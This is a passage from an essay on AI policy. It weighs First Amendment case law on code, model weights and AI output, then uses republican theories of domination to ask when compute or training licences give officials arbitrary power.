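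In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program can be speech, just as a recipe is speech even though following it requires an oven. But a cook must read a recipe, understand it and decide to act before it has any effect, whereas a program can copy a film and send it round the world after a single click. The court concluded that code has both a speech component and a non-speech component. Congress's ban targeted the non-speech component, just as a ban on skeleton keys would apply to keys that happened to have a slogan on them. The court therefore treated Congress's ban as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. Corley could point to less restrictive alternatives, such as punishing the people who copied films, but the court held that a content-neutral rule need not be the least restrictive one available, provided it does not burden substantially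 more speech than necessary.

The ruling is binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It left Corley worse off than the export rules left Bernstein, who at least could have applied for permission. But Congress had defined the prohibited technology in a statute and a judge had applied the definition after a trial, so no official could decide at will who could publish. Both outcomes fit the rule in *Lakewood*, under which the government may sometimes ban an activity even though it may not let officials license that activity at their discretion.

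### From source code to model weights

A developer who releases model weights publishes a file, as Bernstein and Corley did. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing or using open models. Rozenshtein quotes a similar comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

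The court decisions give this position some support. The Ninth Circuit valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the method, and researchers similarly use published weights to check and extend one another's results. Looking like gibberish would not disqualify weights from protection. The Second Circuit observed that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, and it called the ease of understanding a work irrelevant.

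Rozenshtein, a law professor, replies that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can read a few lines of source code and see what they do, but even a skilled engineer cannot read meaning from billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. He concedes that people can learn from weights, but argues, following the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that this is not enough to make them speech. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights.

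The point about function is the most persuasive of these. How hard weights are to read is a matter of degree, and researchers are slowly learning to interpret them. But nearly everyone who downloads a model's weights does so to run the model. Judge Nelson's description of code as a tool fits weights much better than it fitted Snuffle, which Bernstein had submitted without a component it needed to encrypt anything.

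Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model at all, just as a government could not ban a video game by pointing out that its object code is not speech. He thinks this argument would rarely help, because most people use models that run in the cloud. The First Amendment would also apply if somebody published weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

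A recent ruling on gun designs makes it harder to bring a First Amendment case for protecting model weights. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a plastic pistol with no serial number. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It upheld the dismissal of the company's suit because the complaint did not give enough facts to show which kind of code the files contained. The trial judge had invited the company to add those facts, but it had declined.

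*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the decision as both a new test and a new obstacle. Under that test, a publisher must show that the code has an expressive use before it can rely on *Freedman* to put the burden of proof on the censor. A laboratory that released weights alongside a scientific paper so that others could check its findings would have a much stronger case for expressive use than a company that released them so that customers could run a chatbot.

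The ruling may not last, because Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", claiming that the Third Circuit created a split among the appeals courts. According to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the company filed in August, with New Jersey's response due on 11 September.

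### Training runs and AI output

Licensing the training of a model is further from regulating speech than licensing its publication, because a developer communicates nothing by running a training procedure. To claim protection for training, she has to connect it to what the finished model will produce or to the choices she makes in shaping it.

Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, including a model. He also regards a developer's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails as editorial decisions. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court held that the protection of editorial judgment covers social media companies when they decide which posts to show. Paradis (2024) uses the same case to argue that laws aimed at language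 models raise urgent First Amendment questions.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model's output is not speech, because a model has no intention to communicate, and that users therefore have no speech right to receive it. The legal scholar Salib agrees that output is not protected speech, but argues that governments also burden speech when they regulate the tools people use for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. Courts review those rules less strictly. A training licence seems best understood as a rule of this kind, because people use models to write and to learn, so a restriction on building them affects speech indirectly.

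In *Vartuli*, an earlier case that the *Corley* opinion discusses, the Second Circuit considered how people used a program when deciding whether its output was protected speech. The defendants sold software that told users when to buy and sell currency futures, and they advised users to obey it "with no second-guessing". The court let the government require the sellers to register, because users who obeyed mechanically received commands rather than ideas. It accepted that the same output might be speech to somebody who treated it as advice. On this reasoning, an AI model that answers a student's questions has a better claim to protection than one that operates a power station.

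Courts have only begun to consider whether chatbot output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that it was, but she let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* notes that it is still unsettled when the First Amendment should protect machine-generated output without a meaningful human expressive contribution.

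### Disclosure as compelled speech

A notification rule, the lightest control, avoids the objection to prior restraints because it lets the developer proceed without permission. But it can still raise a free-speech claim because it requires her to disclose information, and the First Amendment also restricts the government's power to compel speech.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has brought such a claim against a California law known as AB 2013. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a high-level summary of their training data. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, the company contends that this forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets.

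In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge continued. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough, because a company that wants a law suspended before trial must show that it will probably win. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* predicted that the dispute would continue in the Ninth Circuit. The order is therefore weak evidence that disclosure laws are constitutional, though it suggests that a company needs specific facts about how disclosure would harm it.

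### Which licences the speech argument defeats

Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An agency would grant one when it thought release was in the public interest, with no deadline for deciding and no appeal to a court. If a judge found weights expressive enough for the law of prior restraint to apply, this scheme would fail for the same reasons as the encryption rules, and a developer could challenge it before the agency had refused anyone a licence.

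Congress could fix this problem with a statute that lists the safety tests a model must pass, gives the agency thirty days to decide, and requires the agency to prove its case in court to block a release. That would answer most of the complaint about discretion, because this part of the speech argument applies only to licences without standards and safeguards.

A critic who rejects every licence must show that nobody should need permission to publish weights, however carefully Congress limits the agency. Weights would then need the same full protection as a newspaper article, regardless of what they do when somebody runs them, and the government could block publication only in extreme cases. In the Pentagon Papers case, which the *Bernstein* opinion cites, Justice Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation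 or its people. No agency could prove this about every model above a FLOP threshold.

None of the decisions on code goes that far. The *Bernstein* panel did not decide how strictly courts should review the export rules apart from their licensing procedure, and the courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both weighed the function of code in the government's favour. Under intermediate scrutiny, the repaired licence could survive if the government had good evidence of danger and the threshold did not cover too many harmless models. A critic who still opposes it will usually need the arguments from property or harm, which do not depend on weights being speech.

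Even the complaint about discretion may fail in court when the licence is for training. A rule triggered by the amount of computation, regardless of what the model will later write, looks more like a building permit than censorship. That would change if the agency could refuse permission because it disliked the political views a model was likely to express. Otherwise, a developer facing an agency with unlimited discretion over training could have a strong republican complaint but no First Amendment remedy until she could show that the agency had misused its power against speech.

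## Testing for arbitrary power: the republican objection

A developer whose training run depends on an agency with unlimited discretion can object that the agency holds arbitrary power over her, even if she has no free-speech claim against it. Republicans agree that arbitrary power is power without sufficient checks, but they disagree about which checks are sufficient.

### From a single choice to a dominated person

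Pettit starts with a single choice, a set of options that are up to the person choosing, such as training a model now, training it later or dropping the project. Governments could interfere with this choice in several ways. An official who remotely halts a run removes an option. A legislature that fines developers for unapproved training replaces an option with a more expensive one. An official who falsely tells a developer that her run needs approval misrepresents an option.

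A reward, by contrast, adds an option if the person can refuse it, as Pettit notes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). A government that offers laboratories cheap computing time in return for safety inspections does not interfere with them, provided they can refuse and carry on as before.

Republicans hold that the power to interfere at will is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Berlin compared options to doors and held that a free person needs all of them open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one. Such power comes in degrees, depending partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the doorkeeper to use it. An agency that must win a court case before stopping a training run therefore has less power over the developer than one that can stop it by email.

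Pettit separates power that somebody holds from power that somebody might acquire. An official who can already close a data centre at will dominates the people who depend on it. If a legislature might one day create such an official, those people face a risk of domination, which Pettit thinks should worry them only as far as it is probable. Some critics think the probability of interference captures the whole republican concern. Pettit also holds that agents must know they have the means to interfere in order to dominate. So an agency does not dominate anyone through an emergency power that all its officials have forgotten, although it may once one of them rediscovers it.

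The last step is to move from the choice to the person. Pettit considers a person dominated if she lacks security in her basic liberties. She needs enough protection, though not complete protection, to pass what he calls the eyeball test, which means she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. She has little reason to defer to an official who can only charge her a small late fee, but good reason to defer to one who can hold up her work for a year. The software vendors who dared not criticise export regulators in the 1990s seem to have faced that second kind of power.

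### Arbitrary power and arbitrary decisions

Pettit uses "an arbitrary power of interference" descriptively, to mean a power to interfere without sufficient checks. "A power of arbitrary interference" instead implies a judgement about the decisions themselves, for instance that they are unreasonable or unjust.

Suppose an agency refuses to approve a training run because an earlier version of the model helped testers design a pathogen. The agency has a good reason, so its decision isn't arbitrary. But its power is still arbitrary if no law required it to have a reason and nobody could have overturned its refusal. Now suppose another agency, under strict rules and a vigilant court, refuses a run because an official misread the application. The decision is unreasonable, but the agency doesn't have arbitrary power if the developer can get the mistake corrected.

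Anyone alleging arbitrary decisions has to examine what the agency has decided, while anyone alleging arbitrary power has to examine the statute and how appeals work in practice. Neither a good record nor a single bad decision is therefore enough to settle the republican objection.

The distinction also keeps the definition of freedom separate from what is right. If "arbitrary" meant "unjust", people would have to agree whether a licence was justified before they could say whether it reduced anyone's freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism warns that freedom would then collapse into a general account of the human good.

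Arbitrary power can also be predictable. If everyone knows which companies an agency's head dislikes, they can predict its refusals, but those companies are still at the head's mercy. And officials can have discretion without having arbitrary power. The same entry gives the example of the Federal Reserve, to which Congress has delegated wide discretion. This need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as the bank must answer to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. Republicans accept that courts and agencies will always need some discretion, because no set of rules can cover every case. They therefore can't reject an AI regulator merely because its officials exercise judgement.

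### Public rules or popular control

Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has often written with Pettit, proposes a procedural standard under which power is not arbitrary to the extent that it is reliably constrained by "effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" to everyone concerned. These constraints must also hold when circumstances change. A training threshold that the legislature sets and the courts enforce would meet this standard, but an internal policy that the agency can withdraw at will would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, Lovett denies that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all.

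An outsider can apply this standard fairly easily by reading the rules and checking whether anyone enforces them. But it permits some very unfair arrangements. Lovett imagines a society in which one group holds most of the power and uses it for its own benefit. The other groups ask only that its privileges be written down and that independent judges enforce them impartially, and the powerful group agrees because the rules will still favour it. Lovett's earlier work treats this change as a reduction in domination. He was even willing to say that regimes like Jim Crow and apartheid might cease to be dominating if officials strictly followed explicit rules, though they would still be oppressive for reasons other than domination.

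This is hard to accept, because the favoured group can still rewrite the rules without consulting anyone else. The same problem could arise with AI on a smaller scale. Suppose the largest developers persuade a legislature to adopt licensing conditions that only they can afford to meet, and an agency then applies those conditions with perfect consistency. The agency has little arbitrary power under Lovett's standard, but a small laboratory would object that it had no say in the conditions.

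Pettit's democratic standard takes account of that complaint. It treats power as non-arbitrary to the extent that the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly, and it requires citizens to have an equal share in controlling the state. Pettit describes three powers through which a state could dominate its citizens:

- **Corralling power** lets the state keep people inside its borders. Citizens can remove it by upholding a constitutional right to leave.
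- **Discriminatory power** lets the state treat like cases differently. Citizens can limit it through general, public and stable laws, with independent courts to apply them.
- **Discretionary power** lets the state impose whatever uniform laws it chooses. Citizens can limit it through elections and by contesting decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

An agency has discriminatory power if it can refuse one developer's training run and approve a rival's on identical evidence. A minister has discretionary power if he can lower the training threshold for everyone from 10^26 to 10^23 operations without anyone else's agreement. Lovett's standard works well for the agency but less well for the minister if published rules allow him to make the change. Pettit would still ask whether citizens had any control over it.

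Pettit adds a test for whether a system of popular control protects each citizen as well as the majority. In his example, a person who learns that the state will build a prison in her backyard should have good reason to regard this as tough luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have reached the decision without any hostility towards her. Her own opinion does not settle the matter, since she could be mistaken. The system can pass even if some officials disliked her, provided the proper procedure would have led to the same result. Similarly, a developer whose application fails should have good reason to think that anyone with the same test results would have failed too.

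Equal control is much harder to observe than public rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the vast majority of citizens do not meaningfully control their state. A republican could say a fair share of control is enough, but fairness is a moral idea, and Pettit wanted to keep moral ideas out of the definition. It therefore makes sense to use Lovett's standard as a minimum and then ask how much the affected people control the rules.

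### A checklist for official discretion

Pettit's example of lifeguards shows how a useful power can turn into a dominating one. A local council hires them and gives them plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. The lifeguards would dominate the beachgoers if they also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI agency could likewise have a limited power to stop a training run on specified evidence of danger, or an unlimited one to decide who is fit to train models.

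Six features help to show which kind of power an agency has.

| Feature | What a republican looks for | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory purpose | The legislature has stated what the power is for | The agency may act for any reason it considers desirable |
| Published criteria | Applicants know in advance what they must show | Officials apply unpublished guidance |
| Reasons given | The agency explains each decision in terms outsiders can examine | The agency cites its expertise and says no more |
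| Independent appeal | A body outside the agency can reverse a decision in time to matter | The same department reviews its own refusal |
| Public contestation | Users, researchers and other citizens can challenge rules and approvals | Only licensed companies have a hearing |
| Expiry | The power lapses unless the legislature renews it | An emergency power has no end date |

Purpose and criteria come mainly from Lovett's standard. Reasons, appeal and contestation follow the requirements for popular control in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism. Officials must give reasons that the public can debate, everyone must have an equal opportunity to contest decisions, and impartial forums must hear objections. The entry rejects decisions that bureaucrats justify by technical expertise alone. An AI agency will often be tempted to make such decisions, because its evidence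 will be technical and some of it will be too dangerous to publish. It could still give a court the full evidence in private and publish a summary of its reasons.

The case for making an agency's power expire can be inferred from Pettit's standard. If the power lasts until somebody repeals it, those who want to keep it need only block a repeal. If it lapses after five years, they have to persuade a new legislature to renew it, and opponents get a regular chance to contest it. But very frequent expiry would conflict with Lovett's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that rules that change daily are no better than no rules, and a developer planning a two-year project has reason to want the rules to last for two years.

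Counting a proposal's features is not enough, because some are of little use without others. A court can't do much with an appeal if the statute contains no criteria, as the *Bernstein* panel suggested about encryption licences. Good criteria are little help if the agency can rewrite them while an application is pending. An appeal that takes three years may come too late for a company whose chips are out of date by then.

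Public contestation gives rights to people who may want more control, as well as to developers. A citizen who thinks the agency has approved a dangerous model should be able to challenge the approval. If companies can appeal against refusals but nobody else can contest approvals, the scheme protects only one of the groups subject to the agency's decisions.

Republicans disagree about whether courts should have strong powers to strike down legislation. The checklist doesn't depend on the answer, since it only requires that someone independent can overturn an agency's decisions.

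### Whose freedom is at stake

The largest training runs belong to companies, but Pettit assumes that domination matters only for its effect on natural persons, in this case the individuals within the company. An AI company that objects to an agency's power therefore has to identify the people whose freedom is at stake, such as engineers who are afraid to criticise the agency because their jobs depend on its goodwill.

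People outside the company may have a stronger complaint than the company itself. If an agency could withdraw a company's licence at will, it could press the company to change its model's answers about the government. Officials could then mislead millions of people about their options, which Pettit counts as interference. He gives communicating with others as an example of a basic liberty, so this threat is more serious than a delay to the company's next product.

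Training a very large model is a weaker candidate for a basic liberty. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit requires basic liberties to be both co-exercisable and co-enjoyable. A liberty is co-exercisable if each person can exercise it however many others are doing so at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes. It is co-enjoyable if it keeps its appeal when many people exercise it. Speaking to an assembled audience whenever one likes doesn't qualify, because nobody would enjoy it if everyone else were speaking too.

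A training run of 10^26 operations occupies thousands of chips, and there are far too few chips for everyone to do a run of that size. So the liberty to train at this scale is not co-exercisable. It may not be co-enjoyable either, because part of the appeal of training the most capable model is that competitors don't have one.

A developer could reply that this describes the liberty too narrowly. Pettit distinguishes general, upstream liberties from the specific, downstream ones that follow from them. Someone free to communicate her thoughts is therefore free to send a particular message, so the law need not list every message. He also says everyone may have the same liberty to travel even though only a few can afford a private aeroplane. Similarly, everyone might have the same liberty to own and trade property, and a huge training run might be an expensive way of using it.

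This is the developer's best argument, but it gives her only limited support. Pettit protects downstream liberties only if they are consistent with other people's basic liberties, and he excludes prohibited hate speech on this ground. A training run that seriously endangered the public would fail the same condition. Property also comes with rules, just as travel comes with rules of the road, and a training licence could be one of the rules of property. The developer would then have to show that the officials behind the licence held arbitrary power, and she would need the checklist again to do so. Nozick had a similar difficulty deciding whether to classify an act broadly or narrowly.

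Using a model, or training a small one, is a stronger candidate for a basic liberty than training an enormous one. Pettit ties basic liberties to what people need to function properly in their own society, and he expects the list to change with technology. Many people can use AI models at once without spoiling them for one another. If ordinary work and study come to depend on them, arbitrary power over access could threaten a basic liberty. A republican therefore has more reason to worry about an official who can cut off individual users than about one who oversees a dozen enormous training runs.

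### Can the state ever cease to be an alien power?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), doubts that any set of checks could free people from domination by the state. As Pettit reports the argument, the state makes coordinated decisions and so has a will of its own, and its power is final and almost impossible to escape. If people are unfree whenever they are subject to an alien will, they could be free under a state only if its commands were commands that each citizen gave herself. This can't happen because citizens disagree, and a developer who voted against a licensing law, for example, can't regard it as her own command.

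Kolodny concludes that people should instead object to being subordinate to other people. An official's power need not make him anyone's superior if he uses it only for impersonal reasons, his decisions apply to him too, citizens have an equal opportunity to influence him, and he answers to them. The state's power would still be alien, but no individual would rank above another because of it.

Pettit accepts that no citizen can turn every law into her own command. But he thinks citizens can constrain the state together, in a way that also protects each of them, and that this shared control is enough. He offers only a sketch to show that the idea is coherent, and does not try to show that any actual state lives up to it.

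He also finds Kolodny's alternative weak because officials might meet its conditions simply by choosing to behave well, and it is not entirely clear whether Kolodny wants anything to force them to. A republican wants citizens to impose the conditions through a constitution or something like it. The conscientious staff of an AI agency might give reasons, treat everyone equally and listen to criticism, although no law obliges them to. Perhaps nobody would feel inferior to them, but the next director could abandon all these practices.

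Kolodny's objection refutes the claim that a well-designed regulator leaves a reluctant developer subject to nobody's will but her own. Pettit does not need that claim, because domination comes in degrees. An agency that courts and legislators can overrule has less power over a developer than one that answers to nobody. A critic of licensing who insists that all state power dominates, however well controlled, has no republican reason to prefer one licensing scheme to another, and her argument would count against the laws that protect her property.

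### Groups that might combine

The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that domination can't be avoided even if we set the state aside. If enough people banded together to stop someone from doing something, they could usually succeed. If their ability to band together counts as power over that person, then everyone is always dominated and no reform can change that.

Pettit and the philosopher Christian List had already answered a simpler version of this problem by arguing that a group can dominate only if it is organised enough to act as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination illustrates their answer with a professor whose students could drive her out of the classroom if they all chose to. A typical class doesn't dominate her, because it is a collection of individuals with no shared plan to drive her out.

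Simpson replied that republicans themselves rely on unorganised groups. They say citizens can keep a government in check, and they have in mind street protesters who belong to no common organisation. If unorganised citizens have power over a government, unorganised students seem to have power over a professor.

Lovett and Pettit respond by distinguishing a group that might form from one that is ready to act. Pettit's example is a person who enters a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate her if each knows that the others would back him up in telling her to leave. They need no meeting or formal organisation. Lovett calls such a group a latent team, because its members have already solved the problem of coordination or are about to. The students are not a latent team if none of them has reason to expect the others to join in.

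This answer seems right, and it suggests a factual question about AI. Only a few companies make advanced chips or rent them out in very large numbers, and together they could deprive a developer of computing power. That possibility alone does not mean they dominate her. But if each company knew that the others would follow as soon as one refused to serve her, they would be a latent team and she would depend on their goodwill.

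Kolodny uses Simpson's work to raise a further problem. If the people are powerful enough to control the state, they seem to form a body that nobody else controls and that could turn on any individual. Pettit replies that the people are a team with a limited set of ready-made plans, such as voting and challenging officials in court, and that none of these is a plan for picking on one citizen. He borrows Lovett's example of drivers, who can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but who don't gain the ability to attack cyclists together by doing so.

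Kolodny objects that the people could stop checking the state and let it do the harm for them. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the state does not also give people a plan for stopping, in which everyone knows their part and expects others to play theirs.

That answer is less convincing when the majority can use an election to target someone. If a party promises to shut down an unpopular company, voters have a plan and can reasonably expect others to follow it. Pettit's reply therefore depends on general laws and independent courts that a majority can't remove in one election. One such protection is the US Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. For the checklist, elections can't replace an independent appeal.

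### What republicans have written about AI

Most republican writing about AI concerns the power of companies and algorithms. In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022), Jonne Maas argues that people affected by machine-learning systems depend on those who develop and use them, and that this dependence raises a problem of domination because there are too few ways to hold the developers and users to account. Maas proposes remedies including external audits and systems designed to be open to challenge.

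Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes a similar argument about social media and online advertising. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window in case targeted advertisements give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. Hamilton also gives two political examples. Elon Musk's company X agreed to Turkish leaders' demands to censor some content before an election, and OpenAI cut off a man who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Voters had no authority over either company's decision.

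Hamilton acknowledges recent research suggesting that social media algorithms may do less harm than people fear, but replies that their potential to influence users is enough for domination. This reply overlooks that if a company's algorithm can't change what people believe, the company doesn't have even an unused power over their beliefs. Evidence about what algorithms can do therefore matters even to a republican. Hamilton's political examples are stronger, because the companies plainly could censor posts or withdraw a service.

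It also matters who is supposed to be dominating whom. Hamilton often attributes the power to algorithms themselves as well as to their developers, whereas Pettit and Lovett think only agents can dominate. Sparks and Jayaram, whose *Rule by Automation* (2022) Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. They suggest that automated government could reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion and making decisions less dependent on their moods. But they add the conditions that citizens must have equal influence over whoever controls the system and must be able to challenge its decisions.

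Jamie Susskind's *The Digital Republic* (2022) also asks for democratic control. In Hamilton's account, Susskind wants algorithms to be technically sound and consistent with moral standards that the community sets democratically. Hamilton objects that a democratic majority could dominate some members of the community through the standards it sets. He also thinks Susskind relies too heavily on national regulation, which multinational companies can escape. His remedies include clearer explanations of recommendations, more control for users, and supranational institutions, like the European Union, that can hold companies to account.

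Hamilton does not discuss compute licensing. His argument can support public control of AI companies, because he regards weak regulation as one reason they have unaccountable power. It can also be used against an equally unaccountable regulator. Neither conclusion follows from the word "domination" alone. Anyone who claims that a compute licence dominates developers has to show, from the terms of the licence, that officials could refuse it more or less at will.

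## Whether the two tests can give different answers

Some philosophers doubt that an official's power to refuse a licence at will adds anything to the libertarian complaint. In their view, unchecked power matters because the official is likely to use it, or because people give things up to keep his favour. A libertarian can count both as interference. If these philosophers are right, the libertarian test is enough, provided people apply it carefully.

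Some philosophers argue that non-domination is just a more obscure name for secure non-interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism traces this suggestion back to William Paley in 1785. Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer revived it in the 2000s, and Lars Moen gave it a book-length treatment in *The Republican Dilemma* (2024).

### How an unused power closes options

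Carter and Kramer hold the pure negative view of freedom, which says that a person is free to do something unless somebody else makes it physically impossible. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen 2023) explains that, on this view, each specific freedom is all or nothing, but a person's overall freedom comes in degrees. Overall freedom depends largely on which actions she can perform in combination and how likely others are to prevent her. A fine for unapproved training leaves a developer free to train, but it takes away her freedom to train and also keep her money.

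An official can rule out a combination of actions without intervening. Suppose a minister would halt a developer's training run if she criticised him. She can train her model or criticise him, but not both. His power over her makes her less free, even if she keeps quiet and he leaves her alone.

Pettit objects that, on the pure negative view, the slave who learns to read his master's moods achieves "liberation by ingratiation". Kramer answers with a story about Barry the Bully, who won't let Ernest eat an apple now but will let him eat it later if he grovels first. Ernest was free from the start to grovel and then eat the apple, so grovelling gains him no new freedom. Barry prevents him from eating it without grovelling. The same reasoning applies to the slave and his master.

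### A hundred training runs

The result depends heavily on what one counts. In an invented example, a hundred developers each plan one training run. Under Regime A, an agency refuses 5 runs under published criteria, and the developers can appeal to a court. Under Regime B, a minister can stop any run at will. He stops 1, and 20 other developers keep quiet about his policies to stay in favour.

Counting stopped runs favours Regime B, by 1 to 5. A libertarian who counted nothing else would prefer the minister to the agency.

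The result changes to favour Regime A if one counts the developers who can't both train and criticise the government. Regime A has 5, assuming the agency deters no criticism. Regime B has 21, which includes the 20 quiet developers and the one whose run the minister stopped.

The figure of 21 is correct only if the minister would have stopped those 20 runs if the developers had spoken up, and would have tolerated criticism from the other 79. If he would have tolerated it from the 20 as well, they have kept quiet needlessly but haven't lost the combination. If he would have stopped any critic's run, all 100 developers have lost the combination, including those who never wanted to criticise him, because on the pure negative view a closed option counts whether or not anyone wants it.

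A defender of the minister could reply that the 20 quiet developers can still train, while the agency's 5 rejected applicants can't. We can account for this by also counting the combination "train and keep quiet". Each developer whose run is stopped then loses two combinations, and each quiet developer loses one. Developers lose 10 combinations in total under Regime A and 22 under Regime B, so A still does better. But if the chance of retaliation against each critic were only 40%, the expected loss under B would be 2 + (20 × 0.4) = 10, and the regimes would tie. Below 40%, B would do better.

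This is why Moen finds the institutions required by the two concepts of freedom "practically indistinguishable", though he accepts that the concepts themselves differ. Reliably enforced rights make it less likely that anyone will close off combinations of options, and they also help people pass Pettit's eyeball test. In the example, both concepts lead to the same judgment of Regime A, as long as the libertarian counts combinations of options and the threat of retaliation is serious enough.

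### When nobody defers

Suppose the minister is tolerant, everyone knows it, and the 20 developers criticise him freely. Regime B then stops one developer's run and burdens nobody else, while Regime A still stops five developers' runs. B interferes less however interference is counted, but a republican still prefers A, because under B the minister could stop any of the hundred runs whenever he liked.

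A libertarian can count the risks that the minister will change his mind or that his successor will be less tolerant as a probability of interference. But if those risks are negligible, the libertarian has to accept that developers are freer under the minister than under the agency.

Republicans respond that interference can become unlikely in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts their approach with the old "mirror for princes" books, which tried to make rulers better people. Republicans want to make the ruler less of a master, either by curbing his arbitrary power or by making his subjects less dependent on him. Under Regime B, a libertarian might accept a reliably tolerant minister, but a republican would insist on changing the law.

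Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use a simple model to separate an official's power from his character. Let *v* stand for how much the minister wants to stop a run and *c* for the trouble and risk of stopping it. He stops the run if *v* is greater than *c*. Whether he dominates the developer depends on what he would do at other values of *v*, whatever its actual value is. Under Regime B, *c* is only the trouble of signing a letter, so mild irritation would be enough to make him act. If stopping a run under Regime A would mean defying a court and risking his career, only a very reckless minister would do it.

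Protection against every preference a person could conceivably have would make freedom impossible, so Ingham and Lovett don't demand it. Someone's roommate could lock her in the house, but only a deranged person would do so, because he would face a long prison sentence. They call a possible preference "ignorable" if it would make no significant practical difference for everyone to know that the person doesn't have it. Learning that an ordinary roommate isn't deranged would make no such difference. But a slave who learned that her master would never punish her would have less reason to flatter him, so the master's possible cruelty is not ignorable.

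In the original version of Regime B, the 20 quiet developers would speak up if they learned that the minister would never retaliate, so he dominates them under the definition. In the version where everyone already knows he is tolerant, telling them so would change nobody's behaviour. The definition then seems to imply that he doesn't dominate anyone, which is a problem for republicans, who hold that even a benevolent master dominates.

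In *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, Jafarov and Huseynli (2022) press this problem with the example of a husband who has the legal power to confine his wife at home. She is terminally ill and so depressed that neither she nor anyone else cares whether she goes out. Any wish he might have to confine her is therefore ignorable, but he still has the power to do it.

Jafarov and Huseynli also deny that Ingham and Lovett have shown domination to be independent of the probability of interference. Ingham and Lovett describe a husband who would never stop his wife from working, but local employers refuse to hire her because they assume that husbands object. Jafarov and Huseynli reply that the employers are now part of what stands in her way, and that they are very likely to turn her down. Similarly, investors might refuse to fund a developer who criticises the minister, even if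 the minister would never retaliate. A libertarian can object to Regime B because the investors' refusals take away options, and a republican can object because the minister's power causes those refusals.

Ingham and Lovett could answer that even a developer who knows today's minister won't abuse the power would behave differently, if she plans several years ahead, were she also sure that no future minister would. That seems true under almost any real government. But on this answer, the power matters because of what the minister or his successors might do with it, which is close to Carter and Kramer's argument. To condemn a power that will never affect anyone's choices, a republican has to object to the relationship itself, in which the developer trains only because the minister lets her.

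Gerald Gaus thought this led to absurd results. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who secretly kept some nuclear missiles in working order during the 1990s as a hobby. The general never used them, and nobody he could have hit knew about him. Gaus found it counterintuitive that his own freedom would have increased when the general gave up the missiles.

Lovett has tried to avoid this result by claiming that domination requires a social relationship, in which people take account of one another when deciding what to do. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this claim because people can depend on someone they have never heard of. It accepts that the general made everyone within range less free, and treats the case as evidence that institutions had failed to control such weapons. A republican who follows this reasoning must also accept that repealing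 a minister's power can make developers freer even if they never knew he had it.

### Protection also interferes

Protecting people from interference requires some interference with others. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen 2024) gives the example of an estate protected by electric fences and guards that keep other people out. A definition of freedom that requires more protection must therefore exclude more kinds of interference from what counts as a loss of freedom. Under the pure negative view, every act of prevention is a loss of freedom, so the view can't also require protection against what others might have wanted to do. Republicans can require that protection because they don't count interference as a loss of freedom when the people affected control it.

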